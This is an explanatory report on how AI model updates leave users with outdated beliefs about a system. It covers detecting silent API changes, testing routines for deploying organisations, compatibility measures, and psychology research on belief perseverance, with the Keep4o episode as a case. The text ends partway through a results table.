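The missing link to evaluations matters most to people who rely on published test results. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but programmers call dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which one OpenAI tested. Anthropic comes closest to solving this. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. Outsiders still have only the company's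 word that the model answering today is the one in the report. Testing it independently may also violate the terms of service, which at six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

Many organisations get their models from a host, a company that runs models made by others. Abraham and Bucknall graded seven hosts on four criteria, and six of them met three. But the same model can differ from host to host. The numerical precision at which a host runs a model can affect its answers, and only Together AI discloses this for each model. Another host, Replicate, labels every version with a code computed from its contents, so a changed version gets a different label. This is good evidence that providers could make their models traceable.

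A low score means that a company discloses little. It doesn't show that the company changes its models more often than others do. To find out whether it does, someone has to monitor the models themselves.

### Watching for undisclosed changes

Before a language model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some services return these probabilities with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used them to monitor 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x", requested a one-token reply, and looked for sudden shifts in the probabilities.

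The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were among the 19 endpoints they tracked at OpenAI. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. The researchers asked four companies about some of the earlier changes. Two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't answer. The changes are unconfirmed, so some could be in the hardware or software rather than the model, though these can also alter the answers.

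Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace return word probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a method that needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which two first words are almost exactly tied, so that even a tiny change to the model makes it favor one of them. If a model is equally likely to pick either word, it will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five test prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so if it does happen, the model has probably changed.

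In a trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, this method detected eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. They can show that something has changed, but not whether the system has become worse at reading contracts.

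### A testing routine for organisations that deploy AI

An organisation needs its own tests to find out how a change affects its work, whatever the law requires providers to report, because only the organisation knows which cases its staff no longer check.

The organisation should start by choosing a fixed version of the model (a snapshot), if the provider offers one, and recording its name, the date and the settings. It can then decide when to change versions, until the provider retires the snapshot. The system's behaviour may still change, because the provider can alter the hardware and software around the model. Chauvin and colleagues mention that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

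The next step is to collect test cases from real work and write down what counts as a pass. Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the harm a failure would do and giving each group its own threshold. For a programming assistant, they suggest that more than 95% of database code should pass its tests, that all structured data should follow the required format, and that no code should fail a security check. A single overall score could hide a new security problem if the database code improved at the same time. If people use the model through other software, the tests should cover that software too. *Update Opacity* (2026) points out that a new threshold or interface can change how users ought to interpret an output. For example, if a hospital lowers the score at which its screen shows "high risk", the label's meaning changes even though the model is the same.

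Test cases drawn from real work also cover qualities that a provider's own tests may leave out. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studies the Keep4o movement, which grew out of OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o. It concludes that a technically successful replacement may not preserve the value of established uses. For example, if staff need an assistant's summaries to be short enough to paste into a form, the test should check their length.

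The organisation should then run the cases on a schedule, and again whenever the provider announces an update or a monitor detects a change. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) advises using a fresh set of cases as well as the fixed one, since the fixed set may not cover new kinds of request. If an application has several steps, such as a safety check, a search and an answer, *AI Assurance* recommends retesting each one when the model changes.

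The organisation should compare the results case by case. Suppose the old and new versions each get 180 of 200 saved cases right. Even so, 15 cases may have gone from right to wrong and another 15 from wrong to right. Someone should read those 30, because the 15 new failures are where staff are most likely to trust an answer they shouldn't. Abbas and colleagues also suggest tracking how often the system's type of response changes, such as from answering a request to passing it to a person. This won't reveal a wrong answer that replaces a right one, so the organisation still has to mark the answers.

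Some cases will change by chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered 27% of a set of opinion questions differently in June than in March. When they ran the same version twice, the answers differed on only 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% was a real change. An organisation can measure the chance variation in its own cases by running the old version twice while it is still available.

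Reusing the same cases also makes a test more sensitive, since a hard question is usually hard for both versions. If an update makes 12% of cases newly wrong and 2% newly right, about 110 saved cases are enough to detect the fall from 90% to 80%, instead of 200 from each version. More importantly, the organisation can run them all in a day instead of waiting 20 weeks for new cases to turn up.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. A team that tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three a year even if the system never changes, so it should repeat a failed test before acting on it. Chishti and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried their method on 25 programming prompts, running each one three to five times. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected that the provider had made an unannounced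 change, but with so few runs the failure could just as easily have been chance.

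## Measuring how far old beliefs miss the new version

An organisation can rerun saved cases to learn what its system now gets right. To find out whose beliefs need correcting, it also has to compare what each staff member expects with the test results for both versions, because some staff may have adjusted already and others may never have understood the old version.

### Scoring one person's beliefs

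The comparison starts with a list of the kinds of cases people bring to the system. Before seeing any new output, everyone estimates how often the system will succeed at each kind. This is quick to do. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, people gave 15 pairs of such estimates in a median of 12 minutes. Someone then runs both versions on a sample of each kind and calculates the success rates. If an estimate is close to the old version's rate but far from the new one's, the belief is stale.

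Here is how the results might look for one clerk at the insurance office with the summarising assistant. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of case | Share of work | Clerk's estimate | Old version | New version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main finding after page 50 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 90% | stale, too pessimistic |
| Exception in a footnote | 20% | 90% | 95% | 60% | stale, too optimistic |
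| Short letter | 50% | 95% | 94% | 96% | still accurate |
| Handwritten form | 10% | 90% | 60% | 65% | never right |

The clerk's average miss is the absolute difference between the estimated and actual success rates, averaged over all kinds of case and weighted by each kind's share of the work. It is 6.5 percentage points for the old version and 25 for the new one.

A single question about the assistant's overall success rate would have hidden most of this. If the clerk's overall estimate matched the four separate ones, it would be 76.5%, compared with the new version's actual rate of 84.5%. A manager who saw only those two figures would encourage the clerk to trust the assistant more, which is good advice for long files but bad advice for footnotes.

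The success rates are themselves estimates. If the new version keeps the exception in 30 of 50 test summaries, its true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%, so a clerk who guessed 70% may be right.

A large miss can also be harmless if it doesn't change what anyone does. Vafa and colleagues score a belief with a formula that takes the cost of errors into account:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

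Here y is 1 if the system's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's stated chance that it is right, and α is how much more a wrong answer counts than a right one. The person should delegate a case when b is at least α / (1 + α). Suppose a missed exclusion hurts the office nine times as much as a good summary helps it. The threshold is then 90%, so the clerk passes these summaries on unread, although four in ten lack the exception. Raising the clerk's estimate for short letters from 95% to 99% would not change the decision, because both are above the threshold.

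However, this formula is a poor basis for prizes because people can maximise their expected score by always answering 0% or 100%. An office that gives prizes should instead use the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (the Brier score), because people minimise their expected Brier score by stating what they really think.

### Why a trust rating is a poor substitute

Asking the clerk to rate their trust in the assistant from 1 to 7 would be quicker, but a single number can't show that they trust it too much on footnotes and too little on long files. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, likewise treats trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a decision people make case by case.

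Trust ratings may still help to predict behaviour. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that a person's general tendency to trust does not predict how much they rely on AI. It proposes that trust in a particular assistant, measured just before the next decision, should predict reliance better, with low trust leading people to reject correct advice and high trust leading them to accept wrong advice.

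*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) holds that trust in a model rests on the user's ability to forecast what it will do. If so, it makes more sense to ask decision-makers for a forecast than for a trust rating. Test results can show that a forecast of nine successes out of ten is too high, but they can't show that a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is correct.

### Whether people can spot a wrong answer when they see it

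Stale beliefs would matter less if people could judge each answer on its merits. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether they can, using 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw a language model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia for GPT-4o mini. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence, which participants never saw, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

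They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaging the gaps. They measured discrimination with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

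| Calibration error / AUC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.141 / 0.781 |
| People who read ordinary explanations | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.165 / 0.593 |
| People who read explanations worded to match the model's confidence | 0.150 / 0.694 | 0.225 / 0.652 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

People who read ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did no better. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An update that only makes answers longer could therefore lead people to trust the system more than they should.

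The discrimination result is stronger evidence than the calibration result. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so their set contained more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a wider sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who expected 85% would have been right about trivia in general but looked overconfident in the experiment. An organisation that tests its own staff should use the same mix of cases they meet in their work.

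The matched explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. The researchers showed each question with different levels of certainty to different people, then kept only the ratings where the wording fitted the model's confidence, so nobody saw a matched set. They chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. For GPT-3.5, the average over all possible cut-offs was still better than with ordinary explanations, at 0.203 for calibration error and 0.649 for AUC.

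In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and matched wording didn't make their answers more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Overall, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

There seems to be no direct replication of this study. The closest later test, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), asked people to judge whether AI answers were correct. Participants who saw the model's reasoning were more likely to call an answer correct, whether it was right or wrong, which fits the earlier result. The paper also notes that someone who calls every answer wrong will have the lowest rate of false trust. A test of staff should therefore count how often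 they reject correct answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

A model's own confidence can't replace test results either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) examined 11 models and found that they were, on average, more confident than accurate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.70 to 0.85 for how well models' confidence separates correct from incorrect answers on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% would mean discarding more than half of the correct answers.

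### Compatibility and the hospital example

If people can't reliably judge an answer by reading it, they must rely on what they have learned about the system's strengths, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the full version of their paper on backward compatibility, proposes ways to measure how wrong it becomes. Here h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one, and A(x, u) is true when u is the right action for case x. As before, m(x) is true when the user trusts the system on x.

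- An update is locally compatible with one user's mental model if, for every x, m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) together imply A(x, h₂(x)). In other words, wherever the user trusted the old version and it was right, the new version is right too.
- An update is globally compatible if, for every x, A(x, h₁(x)) implies A(x, h₂(x)), so that the new version makes no new errors at all. Such an update is locally compatible for everyone.

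Few updates meet the global standard, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes to it with the compatibility score:

C(h₁, h₂) = (number of cases both versions get right) / (number of cases the old version gets right)

Their example of the doctor who trusts a readmission system on elderly patients shows what the score can miss. Suppose this time that 400 of 1,000 patients are elderly, and that the errors fall as follows. (These numbers are also invented.)

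| | Patients | Old version's errors | New version's errors | Errors only the new version makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly | 400 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Others | 600 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 16 |

Accuracy rises from 95% to 98%. The old version was right about 950 patients, and the new one is right about 934 of those, so C is 934/950, or 98.3%. Despite these high figures, the number of errors that get past the doctor rises from 4 to 20, because the doctor accepts every prediction for elderly patients and checks all the others correctly.

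A colleague who does the opposite, checking the elderly patients and accepting the rest, would have missed 46 errors before the update and would miss none after it. For this colleague the update is locally compatible, though not globally compatible. Whether the update does harm depends on who is using the system, and you can't tell that from either average.

If the first doctor's estimates matched the old version exactly, they would be 99% for elderly patients and about 92% for the others. The new version's accuracy rates are 95% and 100%. The larger miss, of 8 points, only wastes the doctor's time, because the new version makes no errors on the 600 younger patients. The 4-point miss is dangerous because the new version makes five times as many errors on elderly patients, whom nobody checks. A doctor who knew the new rates would check the 400 elderly patients instead and catch every error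 with 200 fewer checks.

Breaking C down by group is less informative than counting the errors that would get through if everyone kept their present habits. For elderly patients, C is 380/396, or 96%, which would alarm few people. To count the errors, the hospital needs to know which cases each doctor checks.

### The game with a changing partner

To test whether an update can make people worse off, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game. In each of 150 rounds, the player saw a box-like object and a recommendation from an AI called Marvin on whether it was defective. The player could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press "compute", which always gave the right label but earned nothing.

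Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. Accepting every answer earned nothing on average, because the gains from right answers (0.8 × 4) equaled the losses from wrong ones (0.2 × 16). To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed. Marvin's errors followed a rule based on visible features. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so nobody could get better at the task itself.

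After 75 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for three groups of players. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same, so everything they had learned still applied. The second group got a compatible update, which shrank the boundary, perhaps from all blue squares to small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin err on objects it used to get right.

Players with the compatible update did better than they would have with no update. Those with the incompatible update did worse, even though their partner had become more accurate. Their scores fell after the change and levelled off again once they had learned the new boundary.

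The effect was probably so lopsided because of the payoffs. A player who knew the old boundary and accepted everything outside it would earn 320 cents per 100 rounds. After a compatible update, the same habit would still earn 320 cents, and learning the new boundary would add only 20. If an incompatible update instead moved all of Marvin's errors to objects the player used to accept, the old habit would give 65 correct acceptances and 15 wrong ones, for a total of 20 cents. If a wrong acceptance cost 4 cents instead of 16, the total would be 200. Much of the harm therefore comes from the high penalty, which Bansal and colleagues chose to imitate high-stakes work. An incompatible update to a tool that suggests email subject lines would matter much less.

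*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) classes this game as an artificial task. Such tasks are easy for lay people and keep out confounding factors, but the results may not carry over to real applications. The system's errors may well follow a visible rule more neatly in the game than they would in real use. On the other hand, players found out after every round whether they were right, so they could correct a stale belief much faster than a doctor who waits a month to learn whether a patient has returned.

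### How compatible ordinary updates are

Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility on real data about criminal reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, as a developer might after collecting more data, and averaged the results over 500 runs. In the table, AUC measures how well a classifier ranks people by risk.

| | Logistic regression: AUC | Logistic regression: C | Neural network: AUC | Neural network: C |
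|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital deaths | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every update improved the ranking, but the new classifiers misclassified 24% to 60% of the cases the old ones had classified correctly.

Some of the incompatibility behind the 0.40 may come from the cut-off that turns a risk score into a yes or no. If the old version was right on a share a of all cases, the new one can be right on at most 0.4a + (1 − a). So if a was above 62.5%, the new version got fewer cases right overall, even though it ranked them better. These are also simple classifiers, and going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than most updates to a finished product.

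Developers can train for compatibility. Classifiers normally learn by minimising a loss L, which is large when the model is confidently wrong. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

L_c = L + λ_c × D

D equals L on cases the old version got right and zero otherwise. With λ_c set to 1, an error on a case the old version got right counts double. The researchers also tried rewarding the new model for imitating the old one's probabilities, but this teaches it the old mistakes too, unless the imitation covers only the cases the old model got right. As λ_c rises, compatibility at first improves with little loss of performance, but further gains reduce performance more sharply. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* suggests that when compatibility would reduce performance too much, developers should accept the incompatibility and explain to users what has changed.

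### Compatibility in language models

Later research applies the same idea to language models, mostly under the name "negative flip", a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Published rates are not always comparable, because papers divide the number of flips by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all cases, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old version got right, which gives 1 − C. In the hospital example the two rates are 1.6% and 1.7%, but if the old version is right only half the time, the second rate is twice the first.

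Written answers are harder to score, since a summary can get slightly worse without being wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) therefore calls for compatibility measures that work with continuous quality scores. It also counts a change from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer as an inconsistency, which makes sense if users have learned to work around the old mistake. For example, staff who know that an assistant always swaps the day and month can correct its dates, but their correction no longer works if an update makes it get the year wrong instead.

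Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of small open-weight models. Five updates within the same model family raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on a set of 500 short programming tasks, each new version failed 17 to 40 that the old version had solved. Some of the answers that changed were to questions that look easy. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

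The old version's low confidence predicted which cases an update would break in some tests but not others. On one set of multiple-choice questions, it predicted flips fairly well, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84. On one of the two programming sets, the AUC was 0.44 to 0.64, which is close to chance, so a programmer can't safely assume that the new version still handles the tasks the old one handled with confidence.

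A new version can also get worse at one subject while improving overall. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran two pairs of models ten times on each of 2,000 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 overall but worse at physics, and Qwen3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 but worse at law. Qwen3 was reliably better than Qwen2.5 on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. Some of this movement is expected, because a model that always answers a question correctly can only get worse on it. But that wouldn't explain why Llama got worse at physics and Qwen got worse at law.

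These studies compare models with one another and don't test people who had learned to rely on the old version. The models also have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the much larger models most people use.

Cacioli's results give organisations a reason to run each question more than once when comparing two versions. For the Llama pair, a single run of each question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged weren't reliable. Three runs per question would have been enough for a reliability of 0.90, on a scale where 1 means no measurement noise. The insurance office would therefore summarise each test document three times with each version before deciding that a clerk's belief about footnotes is stale.

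## Why people keep the old belief

Suppose the tests confirm that the clerk's belief about footnotes is stale. The clerk has used the new version for weeks and has seen it drop exceptions, yet still expects nine summaries in ten to keep them. Psychologists have found several reasons why people hold on to beliefs like this one. Most of their experiments used urns, firefighters or business students rather than AI systems, so some of the findings apply to AI better than others. (Firms have an inertia of their own, which comes from procedures and contracts as well as beliefs.)

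### Adding new cases to old ones

Experience with the old version can outweigh experience with the new one simply because there is more of it. Take a second clerk, who checks whether the assistant copies policy numbers correctly. The old version got 190 of 200 right, and the new version has got 15 of 20 right. If the clerk doesn't know about the update, or ignores it, all 220 cases go into one record:

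(190 + 15) / (200 + 20) = 205 / 220 = 93.2%

The new version's success rate so far is 75%, so the pooled estimate is about 18 points too high. If the new version stays at 75%, the pooled estimate will still be 85% after 200 new cases and will reach 80% only after 600, which would take 60 weeks at ten cases a week. A newer colleague who had seen only 20 old cases, 19 of them right, would already be down to 85%. After an update, long experience can make someone's estimate worse, even though it is usually a reason to trust their judgement.

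The clerk could instead use only the 20 new cases. That removes the stale evidence but leaves very little to go on. With 15 successes in 20, the 95% interval runs from roughly 53% to 89% (by the Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples). The new version could succeed only slightly more than half the time, or nearly as often as the old one.

Those 20 cases are much better evidence that the system has changed than of how much worse it has become. If it were still right 95% of the time, the chance of five or more errors in 20 cases would be about one in 400. This holds only if the clerk started counting on the date of the update, because the worst run of 20 cases in a year will look bad even if the system hasn't changed.

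One compromise is to give old cases less weight. If each one counts for a tenth of a new case, the old record counts as 19 successes in 20, and the combined estimate is 34 out of 40, or 85%. But the right weight depends on how likely the update was to affect policy numbers, which the clerk can't know. If the office has a few hundred saved cases, it is better to run the new version on them.

It is uncertain how often people pool their experience like this. They have little choice if they can't tell that anything has changed, as in the face-recognition study by Mohanty and colleagues. The players in Bansal and colleagues' defect-spotting game did learn the new error boundary, but they got feedback after every round, which the clerk would not.

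### Reacting too little or too much

Someone who suspects a change still has to decide whether a surprising error is a sign of it or just bad luck. Massey and Wu (2005) studied this problem in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. A computer drew balls from an urn that held mostly red ones, but before each draw it might switch permanently to an urn that held mostly blue ones. Forty people at the University of Chicago each watched 18 sequences of ten balls, and after every ball they stated the probability that the switch had happened.

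The participants knew the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch, so each question had a correct answer. Let p be the probability, before the next draw, that the switch has happened. Let q be the chance of a switch before each draw, and let d be how many times likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one. After a blue ball, the odds that the switch has happened are:

odds = d × (p + q(1 − p)) / ((1 − q)(1 − p))

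The same formula works for an AI system. Suppose it is right 95% of the time before an update and 75% afterwards. An error is then five times as likely after the update, so d is 5. Someone who starts out certain that nothing has changed should react to the first error as follows:

| Chance of an update before each case | Probability of a change after one error |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9% |
| 20% | 56% |

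With a 2% chance of an update, it would take three errors in a row to raise the probability to 77%. How much a user should worry about an error therefore depends heavily on how often the provider changes the system.

Massey and Wu tested 12 combinations of the chance of a switch, from 2% to 20%, and the urns' mix, from 60/40 to 90/10. They found that people paid too much attention to the balls and too little to these two settings, a tendency they call system neglect. With the 60/40 urns, a blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue urn, but according to a model fitted to the answers, people reacted as if it were about 2.1 times as likely. With the 90/10 urns, it is 9 times as likely, and people reacted as if it were about 5.5 times. Overall, they reacted too little to blue balls in 11 of the 12 combinations. The shortfall was largest where switches were most frequent and the balls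 most informative. There, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23 points but raised it by 12.

Massey and Wu's results also bear on pooling, because they found that people gave only slightly less weight to older balls. But each sequence was only ten balls long, so this is weak evidence about someone who has used a system for a year.

System neglect could make people who use AI either overreact or underreact to signs that a system has changed. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" name pointed to ten releases in nineteen months, so someone who brought it ten cases a week would have met a new version about once every 80 cases. That is rarer than any switch in the experiment, and a single wrong answer is usually a noisy signal. System neglect is most likely to cause overreaction when changes are rare and signals are noisy. It explains stale beliefs better when the sign of a change is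 unmistakable, for example when an assistant that never read past page 50 quotes page 180. Users also have a harder job than the participants did, because nobody tells them how often the system changes or how much one error means.

Practice helped the participants a little. System neglect was strongest in the first few sequences and then persisted at a lower level, even though participants learned after each sequence whether and when the switch had happened. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013), a follow-up with the same 12 kinds of environment, found that experience improved performance clearly in some environments and hardly at all in others, depending largely on how consistent the feedback was.

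### Explanations that outlive their evidence

People can keep a belief even after they learn that the evidence for it was worthless. In two experiments, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975, *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*) asked 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They gave the participants false scores, then explained that the scores were random and decided in advance. The participants understood this, but those given high scores still rated their own ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those given low scores. Observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, made the same mistake about the participants.

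People keep an old belief partly because they invent an explanation for what they have seen, and the explanation still seems convincing after the evidence has been discredited. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested this with two made-up case histories, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. Half the participants read a version in which the successful firefighter liked taking risks, and half read one in which he was cautious. In the second experiment, with 60 students, some participants had to write an explanation for the relationship between risk-taking and success that their version suggested. The researchers then told them that the cases were fictitious.

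At the end, all participants estimated how much more often good firefighters choose the risky option than bad ones do. Among participants who never learned that the cases were fictitious, the two halves' average answers differed by 111 percentage points. Among those who did learn it, the gap was 54 points if they had written no explanation and 74 points if they had, so between half and two-thirds of the effect remained. On this question alone, the extra effect of writing an explanation could be chance, but it was statistically significant when the researchers combined three measures. One participant warned the researchers that the experiment would fail because nobody could believe the opposite relationship, although half of the participants had read evidence for it.

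The firefighters in these experiments were invented, but the clerk's old cases were real, and much of what the clerk learned from them still holds. The assistant in the insurance office, for example, handles short letters as well as before. News of an update is therefore a weaker reason to drop a belief than news that the evidence was fake, and some persistence is sensible. Anderson and colleagues similarly concede that even poor evidence can draw someone's attention to a real cause, and that the person may then be right to keep believing in it.

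The effect of explaining is probably the part of their result that carries over best. If a clerk has decided that the assistant "loses concentration" in long files, that theory sounds just as plausible after the provider has removed the page limit. This is a good reason to collect people's predictions before asking for their reasons. It would also be unwise to have staff explain in writing why the old version failed just before telling them that the new one doesn't.

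When Ross and colleagues told participants that the scores were random and also described the perseverance effect to them, the participants' false beliefs about their own ability generally disappeared. But Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point out that little research has examined whether debriefing completely removes the effects of false information.

### First impressions

The order in which someone sees a system's successes and failures shouldn't affect their final estimate unless the system has changed, in which case the latest cases should count for more. A strong first impression instead gives the most weight to the oldest cases. Anderson and colleagues mention further experiments in which false first impressions of people's persuasiveness and logical reasoning persisted after the evidence for them was gone.

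Good first impressions of an algorithm may fade once people see its results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, told participants that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated statistical model to predict how well business students would do. People who knew only this rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale. Those who had also watched it make 15 predictions, with the true result after each, rated it 2.49. The study did not compare different orders of the same predictions, so it wasn't a test of order, but it suggests that advertising is a poor explanation for long-lasting optimism among people who see a system's results.

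A bad first impression is more likely to last, because people who think a system is useless stop trying it.

### Giving up after a visible error

Dietvorst and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people would still use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of five studies, 361 participants predicted how students would rank in their business-school class. They saw the results of their own predictions, a statistical model's, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

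People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This cost them money, since their own predictions earned $1.38 on average and the model's would have earned $1.78. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters perform, and the model did better for 83% of them, but as a group they were still among the least likely to pick it. The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, even though their average error was nearly twice the model's. It also happened when the alternative was another person's predictions, so conceit isn't the whole explanation.

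Seeing the model make errors lowered participants' confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person make larger errors lowered their confidence in that person in only one.

People who drop a system after an error also lose the experience that would correct their opinion of it. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't measure this effect, because their participants made one choice and got no further feedback until the end. But it can happen even if nobody overreacts. Suppose 1,000 employees try an assistant that is right 80% of the time, and each gives up if the first two answers are wrong. About 40 will give up, having only seen it fail. The other 960 will carry on and gradually learn its real success rate. If an update then raises the rate to 95%, the 40 won't find out. Overly optimistic users can correct their opinion more easily, because they keep using the system and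 will see its errors if they check.

The experiments may exaggerate how readily people give up on a modern assistant. Participants had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, whereas someone using an assistant can edit its drafts or use it only for easy jobs. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same three researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

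People also don't dislike algorithms in general. Participants who had not seen the statistical model perform had more confidence in it than in human predictions, by 3.04 to 2.70 in the first study and 3.75 to 2.92 in the largest. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes 2019 research by Logg and colleagues in which people were more likely to follow identical advice when it came from an algorithm than from a person, though experts were less inclined to do so. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) summarises 2019 work by Castelo and colleagues, which found more aversion to algorithms for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people mostly went along with the language model's answer.

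When staff avoid a new tool, it would be more useful for their manager to ask what they saw it get wrong, and whether that was before the last update, than to assume they dislike machines.

### Noticing a change and misreading it

All of these mechanisms can keep a belief in place when people miss a change or underestimate it. But people can also notice a change, react strongly and still be wrong about what changed, as may have happened when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

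On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. The protests returned in early 2026, when the company announced that it would retire the model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user had named their assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others said GPT-5 was less creative or had a worse manner. Many objected mainly to losing the choice. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said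 little or nothing about choice.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they show what the protesters cared about but not what most ChatGPT users thought. The protesters seldom cared about test performance. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, found the same in 150 posts from the first 48 hours. Emotional attachment was the main theme of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, and only six posts in either language compared how well the two models worked. Naito stopped at 48 hours because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without documenting the changes, so later posts might have been about a different version.

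A common complaint was that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tried to test this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 ten-turn conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, self-harm and romantic attachment to the AI. The researchers ran each conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated system scored each of the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

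| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

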